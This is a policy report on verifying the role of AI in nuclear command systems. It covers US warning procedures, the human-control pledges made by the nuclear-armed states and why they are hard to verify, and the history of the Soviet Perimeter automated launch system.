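# Verifying the Role of AI in Nuclear Weapons Systems

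## Nuclear command systems, AI and the meaning of verification

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Each needs to be able to detect an attack and send its leader's orders to its weapons. The sensors, computers, links, people and procedures that do this are called nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Armed forces are adopting artificial intelligence (AI) quickly, and several nuclear-armed states have pledged to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons whatever else they automate. Other governments have to take those pledges on trust because they cannot look inside a rival's NC3, and even if they could, it is not obvious what they should look for.

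### From a warning to a launch order

Most of what the public knows about NC3 concerns the United States. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) divides the American system into sensors, command posts, communication links and the forces themselves (missile silos, submarines and bombers). The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) estimates that there are 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Together they must meet a requirement the military calls "always/never", which means that a weapon must always launch when the president orders it and never launch by accident or without that order. Other states have designed their systems differently. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes China's system as simpler and free of Cold War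 hardware, and India's and Pakistan's as more centralized, with command hubs close to the political leadership.

A long-range missile fired from Russia would reach the United States in about 30 minutes. Within minutes of liftoff, an infrared satellite would detect the heat of its engine, and computers would compare the signal with those from earlier launches. Ground radars in places such as Alaska and Greenland would later track the missile itself. American practice requires both kinds of evidence. This principle, known as dual phenomenology, calls for two independent sources that rely on different physics, so that a single broken device or a trick of the light cannot confirm an attack.

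The data then reach warning officers. Hayes (2026) examines their 2011 rulebook in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*. His institute obtained the rulebook under the Freedom of Information Act, and newer rules may have replaced it. In it, US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the nuclear forces, gave the officers and their equipment three jobs. Detection means picking out a real launch from a background of aurora, solar glare and known satellites. Discrimination means working out whether the launch threatens anyone who matters to the United States. Notification means passing the result to the command centers. STRATCOM's drafters conceded that the rate of false reports can be adjusted but can never reach zero. The commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defense command, then judges whether North America is under attack.

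The best public account of that judgment at work is Hart and Goldwater's (1980) report to the Senate, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, which describes three kinds of conference call, each more serious than the one before. In a missile display conference, officers at four command posts compared what their screens showed. They held 1,544 routine ones in 1979, and 78 more about detections that might have threatened North America. If the NORAD commander still saw a possible threat, a threat assessment conference brought in senior people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The senators counted four of these in 1979 and 1980. A missile attack conference would have brought in the president, but nobody had ever convened one.

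One of the four involved real missiles, which a Soviet submarine crew had fired in training in March 1980. One missile's projected path crossed Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980) told the president's national security adviser in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the call ended after five minutes, once it was clear that the missiles would land in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East.

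Another false alarm came from a faulty chip. On June 3, 1980, screens at the bomber command showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching, and 18 seconds later they showed more. Bomber crews started their engines. The chip was in a device that packaged NORAD's messages for the other command posts, and it was randomly writing 2s in place of zeros. Officers concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. As Hart and Goldwater explain, some sensors also fed the command posts directly, and those feeds showed no missiles. The numbers also differed from post to post, in no pattern that an attack would follow.

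If the warning has not been dismissed by this point, the president joins an emergency conference with the secretary of defense and military leaders, who describe the attack and set out the options. A separate Congressional Research Service paper on launch authority describes the next steps. An aide carries a case, the "football", that reportedly holds prepared war plans. The president picks one, proves his identity with codes from a card called the "biscuit", and gives the order to the Pentagon and STRATCOM, without needing anyone else's agreement. Missiles from submarines near the coast might take half as long to arrive as a missile from Russia, and some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to take in the information and decide.

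The order goes out as an emergency action message, a short coded instruction to silos, bombers and submarines. Very-low-frequency transmitters reach submerged submarines, and aircraft can relay the message if the ground stations are destroyed. The launch crews check that the message is authentic. Under the two-person rule, two people must agree and carry out their steps together.

### Where AI could enter the chain

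Computers are already used in every part of nuclear command systems. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025), automation and AI have been integral to nuclear operations for decades. The use of trained models is more recent.

In ordinary hand-written code, a programmer spells out the rule, such as raising an alert if a heat source stays above a certain brightness for a certain number of seconds. Another programmer can read that rule and object to it. A model is a program whose behaviour comes from weights, which are numbers learned from data. Its developers might show it thousands of recordings of missile plumes and of sunlight on clouds, while a training procedure adjusts the weights until the outputs mostly match the right answers. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, stresses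 that everything the model has learned is stored in the weights, and that a person generally cannot turn them back into rules by examining them. The model's owner has this problem as much as a foreign inspector does.

Herbert Lin, who studies security and technology at Stanford, also offers a useful way to think about where AI might go. At one end of his range is the officer who writes a report on a word processor that suggests the next word. That is AI in a nuclear command organization, and nobody objects to it. At the other end is the decision to launch, which he says no serious proposal would hand to a computer. The cases worth arguing about lie between:

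- predicting which missile parts will soon fail, so that crews can replace them;
- working out flight paths for cruise missiles well before any conflict;
- merging sensor data that could reveal an incoming air attack;
- offering commanders possible courses of action before or during a war.

In some uses, an AI mistake wastes some spare parts, while in others it could reach the president as advice. Lin adds that the public does not know how any particular state uses AI for any particular task in nuclear command.

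Analysts usually sort the serious cases into three areas. Saltini and colleagues use these areas, and so does *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025). Strategic warning covers the satellites, radars and intelligence that reveal an attack. Decision support is software that gathers, ranks or interprets information for a person who then decides. Targeting covers the choice of what to strike, including fast changes to target lists as new intelligence comes in. Information passes between these areas, so a model that misreads a launch in the warning system can also distort the options on a commander's screen and the order of the target list. Most of the American systems involved also serve conventional forces, which makes it hard to say which AI counts as nuclear.

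Most discussion of human control uses two phrases. With a human in the loop, a system cannot take a given action until a person authorizes it. With a human on the loop, the system acts on its own while a person watches and can stop it. Su and colleagues find that states mean different things by "human control" and may equate it with either arrangement. Even a human in the loop can have very little to do. Lin imagines a chain with no people in it, from the satellites up to a confident recommendation on the leader's desk. The leader still decides, so a human is in the loop, but the leader knows only what the machine has supplied. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without checking it enough, makes this worse. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, expects this tendency to be most dangerous in a crisis, when people are short of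 time and under extreme stress.

Lin applies the point to a real false alarm. On November 9, 1979, NORAD's computers showed a massive Soviet attack because someone had loaded a training tape into the live system. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* recounts that Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, was about to telephone President Carter when he learned that the alarm was false. Lin thinks an AI responsible for combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have concluded that the attack was real, since a good training tape looks exactly like a real attack. That seems right for a model whose only input is the tape. But the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, says that leaders stood down after six minutes because satellite data did not show any missiles. A model with separate access to the satellite data might have detected the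 same discrepancy, so a model's data sources matter here at least as much as its capability.

### Why other states care

A false alarm in one country endangers others, because a state that wrongly believes it is under attack may fire at whoever it thinks is attacking. In 1983 the Soviet Union's partly automated satellite warning system reported American missiles that did not exist. Su and colleagues cite that incident as a warning about immature or poorly tested systems. They also point to a difficulty particular to this field, because there have been so few nuclear crises that developers have little real data to train a model. Failing to detect a real attack is also a concern, and a state that fears it might miss a stealthy first strike has a reason to automate more of its warning system, and to do so faster.

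AI's effect on decision time is more mixed. A model that sorts sensor data quickly could give leaders longer to think. It could also lead them to plan on deciding faster, especially in a state prepared to launch on warning, which means firing its missiles before the enemy's warheads land. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, accepts that AI could have benefits such as better early warning, but thinks faster decisions and less human involvement would probably do more harm than good.

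AI could also increase the fear of a disarming strike. Submarines and mobile missile launchers deter attack because an enemy cannot find them all. If AI made them easy to find, their owner might worry about losing them and feel pressure to use them early. That AI could be entirely separate from the nuclear command system, such as a program that analyzes sonar recordings for a conventional navy. Shanahan also notes that the perception that a state is putting AI into its nuclear command could be destabilizing, whether or not it is accurate. Even a state with nothing to hide therefore has a reason to want a way to show that.

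### What verification means

In arms control, verification means gathering and judging information to decide whether a state is keeping an obligation. Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, takes nearly the same definition from United Nations usage, and warns that computer scientists use the word to mean formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. Verification between states has to persuade outsiders who have reasons to be suspicious. A government could formally verify every line of its own warning software without its rivals learning anything.

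Verification also presupposes an obligation for states to comply with, and there is not much of one yet. Cortino and Murphy found no legal framework that binds nuclear-armed states to keep a human in the loop.

The usual standard for effective verification comes from Paul Nitze, an American arms negotiator, who gave it at Senate hearings on the INF Treaty, the 1987 agreement by which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their ground-launched missiles of intermediate and shorter range. *Presidential Report to the Congress* (Hafemeister, 2005) quotes him as saying that verification is effective if, when the other side breaks the limits "in any militarily significant way", the violation is detected in time to respond and deny it the benefit. It does not require detecting every violation. The paper reviews six Soviet violations of the treaty, such as temporarily parking missiles just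 outside the sites where they were due to be destroyed, and finds none of them militarily significant. In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker added that verification should also reveal patterns of small violations that pose no immediate risk.

Imperfect inspections can still be useful, because a government that might get caught has a reason not to cheat. The CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* made that argument for the INF Treaty. Lin considers limits on AI fundamentally unverifiable, while Mittelsteadt thinks that partial checks are possible and worth designing.

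A confidence-building measure is a voluntary or agreed step, such as a notification, a hotline or a published policy, that reduces mistrust without necessarily proving compliance. In 1976, for instance, the United States and the Soviet Union made an agreement on NUCFLASH messages, which are urgent reports about nuclear incidents. The National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980* published the agreement for the first time. Such a message can prevent a misunderstanding, but the side that receives it still has to decide whether to believe it.

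Some of these steps are transparency measures, which disclose information about policies, systems or practices. Hayes, for example, suggests that nuclear-armed states share their warning procedures. His 2011 rulebook gives an idea of what they would get. A Russian or Chinese officer who read it would learn how American crews were supposed to handle a suspected launch, but not whether they followed the rules or what software they use today.

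An outsider would want to know whether AI is present in an NC3 system, what it can affect, and how reliable it is. Mittelsteadt built his inspection ideas around the first two questions, but he asked which functions an AI could *command*, which is too narrow for nuclear systems. A model that distinguishes missile plumes from sunlight doesn't command anything, but its output can set off the series of calls that ends with the president. Shanahan worries about AI in ordinary intelligence systems, which is even harder to trace and shapes what leaders believe without their knowing it is there.

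Mittelsteadt excluded testing and safety demonstrations from his scope. These bear on reliability and call for a different kind of evidence. An inspector could find a model in a warning center and trace every connection leading out of it without learning how often the model was wrong.

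## What the nuclear-armed states have promised about human control

No treaty limits AI in nuclear command, so an inspector looking for commitments to verify would have to start from political statements. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made at least one since 2022. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a factsheet from an American research and advocacy group, quotes nearly all of these statements and describes a "broad but loose consensus" on keeping a human in the loop. Some of these governments have promised only that a person will make the decision to use nuclear weapons, while others have also promised to keep people involved in producing the information used to make that decision.

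### Who promised what

France, the United Kingdom and the United States made the broadest promise in July 2022. In *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), they committed to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" their decisions on using nuclear weapons. They wrote the paper for a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement that recognizes them, Russia and China as nuclear-weapon states. The paper does not mention AI, so the promise applies equally to a trained model and to an old computer running hand-written rules. An inspector would therefore not have to settle whether a given program counts as AI.

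In October 2022 the United States repeated the idea in its Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's periodic statement of nuclear policy. This version required a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to begin or end nuclear use. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a 2026 interview with two former US officials, Chris McGuire, who worked on the question at the White House, recalls suggesting such a statement in mid-2021. He says Defense Department officials wondered why anyone would hand that decision to a machine. He thinks the sentence got into the review partly because they had more pressing things to argue about. If so, it seems unlikely that anyone first checked which American warning systems it would cover.

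McGuire reads the review's sentence more narrowly than it is written. He thinks AI has to be present throughout NC3, and that only the decision to use the weapons must stay with the president. He expects people to delegate many further decisions to AI once a nuclear war has begun, perhaps including some launches. But the sentence applies "in all cases", with no exception for the later stages of a war. Anyone trying to hold the United States to this promise would have to choose between the text and what officials took it to mean.

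The Pentagon does not plan to replace the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review*. Congress has put its own version of the review's principle of human control into law, and in May 2026 the Trump administration restated the principle in a national report to that year's NPT review conference. The new wording keeps a human "in the loop" for "informing and executing" the president's decisions but leaves out the words "all actions critical to". The change may be only stylistic, but it makes it easier to argue that having one person somewhere in the flow of information is enough.

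Britain has also made a narrower promise of its own. In its Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy of June 2022, it pledged to maintain human "political control" of its nuclear weapons "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", which leaves open how much AI those systems contain. The government's *Draft national report pursuant to actions 20 and 21* (2025) ties political control to the prime minister's sole power to authorize use. UK Defence Journal's *Britain confirms AI will not be given access to nukes* reports that when Lord West, a member of the House of Lords, asked about AI in nuclear command, the defense minister Lord Coaker repeated that only the prime minister can authorize use. He declined to go further, citing a long-standing policy of not discussing nuclear command in detail. France has kept to the broader text, and its national report to the 2026 conference refers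 back to the joint paper.

China's best-known pledge dates from November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Pranay Vaddi, the other official in the ChinaTalk interview, handled arms control at the National Security Council. He recalls that the United States worked for a couple of years to get this pledge. He would not call it an agreement, only the same sentence in both governments' accounts of the meeting. The pledge covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, but not informing that decision or executing it. A year later, in a white paper on arms control, China wrote that human beings must take "the ultimate responsibility" and that "all relevant weapons systems" must be under human control to prevent unauthorized actions. The sentence does not specify which systems are relevant.

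In October 2025, Su and colleagues still listed Russia, India, Israel and North Korea as states with no clear official position. Russia and India have since taken one. Russia said in its national report to the 2026 conference that human judgment has a "decisive role" (in an unofficial machine translation) wherever nuclear weapons are concerned, and that its top military and political leaders keep strict oversight. Sergei Karakaev, who commands Russia's land-based nuclear missiles, gave a reason for keeping a human in the decision in a December 2024 newspaper interview quoted by Su and colleagues. He called replacing the human "currently impractical" because his force had not yet fully studied even the AI it was introducing for some routine operations. This reason is technical, so better technology could remove it.

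In February 2026 India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". This could be read to include decisions to deploy the weapons or raise their alert level, but Misri did not elaborate. Pakistan told the United Nations that it supports "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" and urged all nuclear-weapon states to endorse the principle. Strictly speaking, this statement only supports commitments by other states. But Pakistan also joined the United States, Britain and France in endorsing the Blueprint for Action from the 2024 summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in South Korea. The Blueprint repeats the 2022 wording about informing and executing decisions on nuclear use, so on paper Pakistan has accepted a wider commitment than China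 or India.

The other two nuclear-armed states, Israel and North Korea, have made no known pledge. Israel does not officially acknowledge having nuclear weapons, and a promise about who controls them would amount to admitting that it has them. North Korea passed a law on nuclear use in 2022 that allows first strikes, but Su and colleagues found no clear position on AI there either.

### A chain with one person at the end

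Herbert Lin's hypothetical warning chain, with no people between the satellites and the leader, is a good test of these texts. Suppose an infrared satellite detects a hot spot. One model classifies it as a missile launch, a second combines it with radar tracks and estimates the targets, and a third ranks the possible responses. The leader's screen then shows a high-confidence warning of an attack and a recommendation to strike. The leader approves the strike, and human crews carry it out.

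| Pledge | Does the chain break it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| US, UK and French paper, 2022 | Yes | No people in steps critical to informing the leader |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Yes | No human in the loop for those steps |
| REAIM Blueprint, 2024 | Yes | Same formula as the 2022 paper |
| US national report, 2026 | Probably | No person helps to inform the president |
| Pakistan's reply to the UN | Arguable | Depends on what "meaningful" requires |
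| Russia's national report, 2026 | Arguable | The leader's approval may count as the "decisive role" |
| India's statement, 2026 | Probably not | A person makes the decision |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | No | A person makes the decision |
| China's white paper, 2025 | No | A person is responsible and has authorized the launch |
| UK AI strategy, 2022 | No | The prime minister keeps political control |

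Even where the answer is a clear "yes", a government could argue that its models only sort data and that the critical step is the final briefing. Su and colleagues point out that no state has fully spelled out which actions count as critical. The term "in the loop" is also hard to apply here. The Pentagon's 2012 definition, as the Arms Control Association quotes it, describes a weapon that needs a human operator to select and authorize attacks on specific targets. That fits a missile better than a program that merges radar tracks and does not attack anything.

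If one officer were put back into the chain to read the models' conclusions and pass them to the president, the United States could claim to be keeping its promise, and a visitor to the command post would see a human at a desk. But the officer would know only what the models had produced and would have no independent grounds for disagreeing. The officers who caught the false alarm of June 1980 had separate access to the evidence, which none of the pledges requires.

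The texts also differ on whether human control must extend to carrying out the decision. Suppose that people brief a leader, the leader orders a strike, and autonomous vehicles then carry the warheads and pick their own targets. This would be consistent with the Biden–Xi statement, because a human made the decision, but it would violate the commitment in the 2022 paper, which also covers executing the decision. Vaddi raises a similar possibility in the ChinaTalk interview, in which a president approves a general option and systems already in the region attack under that approval. He says that no American nuclear delivery system has such autonomy today. Russia is reportedly developing Poseidon, an uncrewed, nuclear-armed underwater vehicle, and it is hard to say what a "decisive role" for humans would require after launch.

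### The dispute over "human control"

Much of this vocabulary comes from talks on lethal autonomous weapons, which states have held since 2014. Su and colleagues trace how those talks partly defined "control." The International Committee of the Red Cross argued that humans must keep significant control over selecting and attacking targets. A 2024 UN report summarized what states think a human operator needs: enough information about the weapon and the situation, the ability to limit its targets and the area and duration of its use, and the ability to change its mission or switch it off. The leader in the example could refuse the recommendation, but he would fall short on the first requirement because he would have too little information to judge when to refuse.

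Governments have not applied these standards consistently to nuclear weapons. For conventional weapons, the United States largely avoids the word "control" and asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment", a weaker standard than its nuclear promise. The difference matters because many American sensors and networks serve both conventional and nuclear forces. An AI model could enter one of these systems under the conventional rule and later inform a nuclear decision without anyone having applied the stricter rule.

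In comments to the United Nations in December 2024 on military AI in general, Russia accepted human control as "an important constraint" and agreed that the human decision-maker bears responsibility for the use of force. But it opposed writing "meaningful human control", "forms and degree of human involvement" and similar phrases into international agreements because international law does not clearly define them.

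The objection has some force, because states do not agree on what "meaningful" adds, but Russia's own phrase, "decisive role", is no better defined. According to Su and colleagues, Russia has also argued that it is premature to discuss frameworks for governing AI while states lack a common understanding. It is hard to see how they would reach one without such discussions. Russia also objects to the terms predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. Someone testing a warning model would want to examine these properties, so an agreement that omitted them could require a human operator without setting any standard for the model.

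States have found it easier to agree on responsibility. SIPRI, the Stockholm institute that published Su and colleagues' study, reports that the UN expert group on autonomous weapons reached consensus on keeping humans responsible for decisions to use weapons. China's phrase "ultimate responsibility" is similar. But responsibility determines who must answer for a decision, and a leader can be fully responsible for a launch he ordered because of a machine's faulty output.

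The disagreement intensified at the NPT review conference in May 2026, a few months after the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23 on AI in nuclear command. In *One Day To Go*, Elbahtimy (2026) compares successive drafts of the conference's final document. The second revision called for the "full and effective maintenance at all times of human control" over nuclear weapon systems. The third, circulated on May 21, referred only in general terms to discussing the risks and benefits of emerging technologies.

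Sethi and Samudra (2026), in *The NPT's Ownership Crisis*, report that the earlier language had unusually broad support, including from Mexico, Switzerland, South Korea and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries. Russia called it unnecessary. They conclude that the nuclear-armed states want to leave human responsibility for nuclear use unsettled so that they can bargain with it. The evidence that these states refused jointly looks thin. InDepthNews (2026) names Russia as the only opponent of the AI language in the earlier drafts. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) does describe the five nuclear-weapon states working together to remove specific commitments, but those commitments were about reducing the number and importance of their weapons.

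Some governments without nuclear weapons dislike the promise for a different reason. In 2023 the United States led a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of voluntary guidelines. American officials dropped the sentence on human control of nuclear weapons from the updated version, for which they were seeking other countries' support. Su and colleagues explain that officials from non-nuclear states had worried, in closed meetings, that the sentence might legitimize a human decision to use nuclear weapons. A government that thinks nobody should ever use these weapons has little reason to sign a text about who may do so. The omission is easy to miss, and the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) still describes the declaration as recommending humans in the loop for nuclear decisions.

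### Whether an undefined promise is worth having

In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) argue that there is no simple way to verify these pledges, even if every nuclear-armed state signed up, and that keeping them might not make anyone safer. Operators may trust a model too much (automation bias) or distrust it when they need to act quickly, and errors can spread unnoticed through connected systems whether or not a person is involved. Without numerical limits on the risk of an accidental launch, they argue, the pledges offer "little more than an illusion of safety".

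The example of the automated chain strengthens the first complaint. Two states could run identical systems, and only one would be breaking its promise. Secrecy is a serious obstacle, but even an inspector with complete access to both systems would have trouble deciding whether either state was in breach, because the states have never settled what "critical" or "decisive" means.

Governments have also done little to fill in the gaps. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* finds it unclear whether the United States or China has taken any steps in line with the Biden–Xi statement. As of July 2026, the Arms Control Association knew of no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to put the principle into practice or enforce it.

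Defenders of the pledges see them as a first step. In the ChinaTalk interview, McGuire stresses that China rarely commits to anything on nuclear policy, and Vaddi thinks the matching sentences at least show that both governments have the same intent. McGuire also argues that the promise is easy to keep, because a president who makes the first decision personally will have a few very stressful minutes, while automating that decision would add a great deal of risk for little benefit. This is probably the best reason to believe the narrow pledges without inspections, since a state that gains little by cheating is less likely to cheat. It is a weaker reason to believe the promise about informing the decision. McGuire expects AI to be hugely beneficial in early warning, so a state would have an incentive to automate there and to interpret its promise loosely.

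A shared norm could still be useful. Su and colleagues think the five NPT nuclear-weapon states have broadly accepted human control as an implicit norm, and they recommend getting all nuclear-armed states to confirm it explicitly. Once a government has made a public promise, others can reasonably ask what it means. Lord West did this in Britain, though he learned only who makes the decision. France told the 2026 conference that the five had committed to a substantive dialogue on building confidence and reducing strategic risks. It was due to begin chairing their regular talks that summer.

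The failed conference document would have let other countries ask such questions directly. According to Elbahtimy, under the third revision each of the five would have had a session on its national report at future review conferences, and the UN's disarmament office would have collected questions from other members in advance. A delegate could have asked the United States which systems count as "informing" the president, or Russia what makes a human role "decisive". The plan lapsed when the conference ended without an agreed document, and the next review conference is in 2031.

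## Perimeter, the Soviet automated launch system that outsiders learned of late

A delegate who asked Russia what makes a human role "decisive" could begin with Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand. The Soviet Union built it so that Soviet missiles would still launch if an American attack killed the leaders who could order a launch. Perimeter went on combat duty in 1985, and the Western public first heard of it in 1993. Several people who designed or oversaw the system have since described it, but they disagree about whether a human had to approve the launch.

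Perimeter relied on sensors, radio links and fixed rules. It had no trained models, so outsiders should have found it easier to understand than a modern system.

### From the switch to the command rockets

Soviet leaders feared that a few American warheads could kill them and cut their links to the missile forces. Bruce Blair (2014), an American analyst and former missile launch officer, writes that US presidents dealt with the same danger by giving some generals and admirals conditional authority to launch. Soviet leaders found that idea abhorrent because they were used to controlling everything from the top. They dug deep command bunkers and built the Dead Hand instead.

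The leaders also had very little time. Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, said that satellites would detect an American launch about 30 minutes before impact, but radar would confirm it only about 14 minutes before. His account appears in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a collection of interviews that a contractor conducted for the Pentagon. A leader could fire on a warning that might be false, or wait and perhaps lose the ability to fire. With Perimeter, a leader could instead switch the system on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow if the attack was real. For this reason, Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who worked on Perimeter, saw it as a protection against hasty decisions.

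Yarynich is also the main source for how the system worked. West Hawaii Today (2012) reports that his superiors assigned him to perfect it when it was in trouble. He described the sequence to *Wired* in 2009, and *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) follows that account. In a crisis, a senior official would turn Perimeter on. It would then monitor a network of radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If it found them, it would check whether its links to the leadership in Moscow still worked. If they did, and 15 minutes to an hour passed without more signs of attack, the system would shut itself down, on the assumption that someone was still alive to give orders. If the links were down, it would pass launch authority to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker.

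David Hoffman, an American journalist and author of *The Dead Hand* (2009), described the bunker in an interview with Daily Kos (2009), a political blog. Three or four officers sat in a concrete globe deep underground outside Moscow, with a checklist of three conditions. The switch had to be on, all contact with the Kremlin and the commanders had to have stopped, and there had to be seismic and other evidence of nuclear strikes. If all three conditions held, the officers could launch. Soviet leaders wouldn't trust generals with this authority, and the duty officers had it only if the leadership had already switched the system on.

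They would have launched command rockets carrying radio transmitters, rather than firing the nuclear missiles directly. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a reference book on Russia's arsenal, these rockets would broadcast the launch order and authorization codes for 20 to 50 minutes as they flew over the missile fields. Missiles in silos could then launch without any action by their own crews. Even in this version, then, the last human decision about those missiles would have been to launch the command rockets. That fits badly with the 2022 Western promise to keep humans involved in executing a decision.

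### Whether anyone had to push a button

In a December 1992 interview with John Hines, who led the Pentagon study, Korobushin described a more automatic system. He said a combination of light, radioactivity and air pressure would trigger the command rockets, with "no need for anyone to push a button". Hines asked whether an earthquake could set it off. Korobushin replied that the system was not on, and that the military would activate it only in a crisis.

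Nine months later Viktor Surikov, a former deputy director of a missile research institute, gave Hines a different account. He said that he and his staff had designed the sensor trigger, and that both his director and the Communist Party secretary responsible for military industry had approved it. But according to Surikov, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev rejected it on the advice of Korobushin, the general who had told Hines that the system worked, and the trigger "was never realized".

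*Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) compares officials' testimony about the automatic trigger. General Andrian Danilevich said that the Soviets had explored automatic triggers but stopped developing them because they were too dangerous and unreliable. Others, including Vitalii Kataev, a defense adviser to the party's Central Committee, said that the military had deployed the automatic trigger. Kataev said it began operating in the early 1980s. In a summary of Kataev's interview, the blogger Rijmenants (2010) explains that the Dead Hand was one of two ways to trigger the command rockets. The rockets could therefore have been operational even if the automatic trigger was not.

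"Automatic" has also referred to two different designs. In Surikov's, the sensors would launch the command rockets. In the one the reference chapter describes, a leader would activate the system, and it would then launch the rockets unless it received an order to stop within a certain time. The planners dropped this idea because the stop order might not get through. The chapter concludes that "by all indications" the Soviets never deployed Perimeter in that form, and that a human at a command center has to order the launch.

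The version with a human crew seems more likely. Surikov had little reason to deny that his own design was ever built, and Danilevich agrees with Hoffman's sources that the Soviets thought a fully automatic system too risky. Korobushin and Kataev, the two main witnesses for a fully automatic system, were not entirely independent. Hines's team tried to question people separately to keep them from influencing each other, but Korobushin was interviewed in Kataev's office, and Kataev joined in.

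But the evidence is thin on both sides. The records of the Korobushin and Surikov interviews are summaries from notes. Surikov knew what had happened to his own proposal but may not have known about anything others built later. The reference chapter warns that there is almost no information about Russian command and control, and it relies heavily on a few writings, including Yarynich's and Blair's. In 2014, Blair still wrote that the Dead Hand "automated retaliation".

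### How outsiders found out

Blair made the system public in a *New York Times* article in October 1993. The Independent reported at the time that other specialists thought his claim unlikely but by no means impossible. Blair had learned about the Dead Hand by interviewing Russian officials, and the CIA and the Pentagon would not comment, according to what appears to be a press report from the same period, reposted as crowroar's *life imitates cold war art*. Yarynich later wrote his own *New York Times* article, "The Doomsday Machine's Safety Catch".

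By then the Pentagon's contractor already knew about the system, since Korobushin's interview took place ten months before Blair's article appeared. The contractor finished its study in 1995, but the public could not read it until the National Security Archive published it in September 2009. Hoffman's book and the *Wired* article also came out in 2009. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, quoted *Wired*'s exchange with James Woolsey, who was running the CIA when Blair's article appeared. Told that the Soviets had built a doomsday device, Woolsey said, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that." Either he was not free to say what he knew, or the news had made little impression on him.

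All of these disclosures came from people who talked, mostly after the Soviet Union had collapsed. In principle, the United States could have learned something earlier through national technical means, a state's own satellites, radars and other sensors for watching another's forces from outside. Soviet engineers began flight tests of the command rocket in 1979. It was an ordinary long-range missile, modified and launched from a silo, so satellites could have detected the launches and radars could have tracked them. Listening posts might have picked up its broadcasts, and satellites could photograph the digging of a bunker.

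An analyst who put all this together would have correctly concluded that the Soviets had a backup radio system for launch orders. This would not have been especially alarming, because the United States had rockets for the same purpose. But the analyst would not have learned the most important detail, which was whether the signal from the sensors ended at a display in front of a duty officer or went on to the rocket's launch circuit. The bunkers in both versions would look identical from orbit, and so would the rockets in flight. Outsiders could not watch the system's routine operation either, since by Korobushin's account it was switched off in peacetime.

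Outsiders can see even less of software that only advises leaders. Schwartz and Horowitz mention VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that estimated the risk of an American nuclear first strike. Its operators fed it selective data that tended to confirm what they already believed about American aggression. That bias contributed to the 1983 war scare, when the Soviets raised the readiness of their nuclear forces during a NATO exercise. VRYAN could not launch anything, and it had no silos or test flights for a foreign government to detect.

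### Reasons to hide automation and reasons to advertise it

The Soviet Union had a military reason to keep Perimeter secret. An enemy planning a first strike would have targeted the bunker, the sensors and the command rockets if it had known where they were. If it had known the system's launch rules, it might also have looked for ways to defeat them, for example by keeping a link to Moscow open so that the system would wait.

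The secrecy is harder to explain if Perimeter was meant as a deterrent, since a threat of retaliation can't deter an enemy who has never heard of it. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation found it "truly bewildering" that so few people knew. But if Perimeter was meant to reassure Soviet leaders that they could wait, as Yarynich explained, only they needed to know about it. Recent pledges of human control give governments another reason for secrecy, because a government that automated its launch decisions after making such a pledge would have to hide it or admit to breaking its promise.

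Other governments might want to advertise such a system. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) worry that a state could use automation to make a nuclear threat believable. Such threats are usually hard to believe when the target can retaliate, because carrying them out would be suicidal. The economist Thomas Schelling compared such a confrontation to a game of chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that a leader who hands the launch decision to a computer does something similar, since fear of retaliation would not stop the computer from launching. They describe Perimeter as defensive, but a state could use the same technology to protect a conquest.

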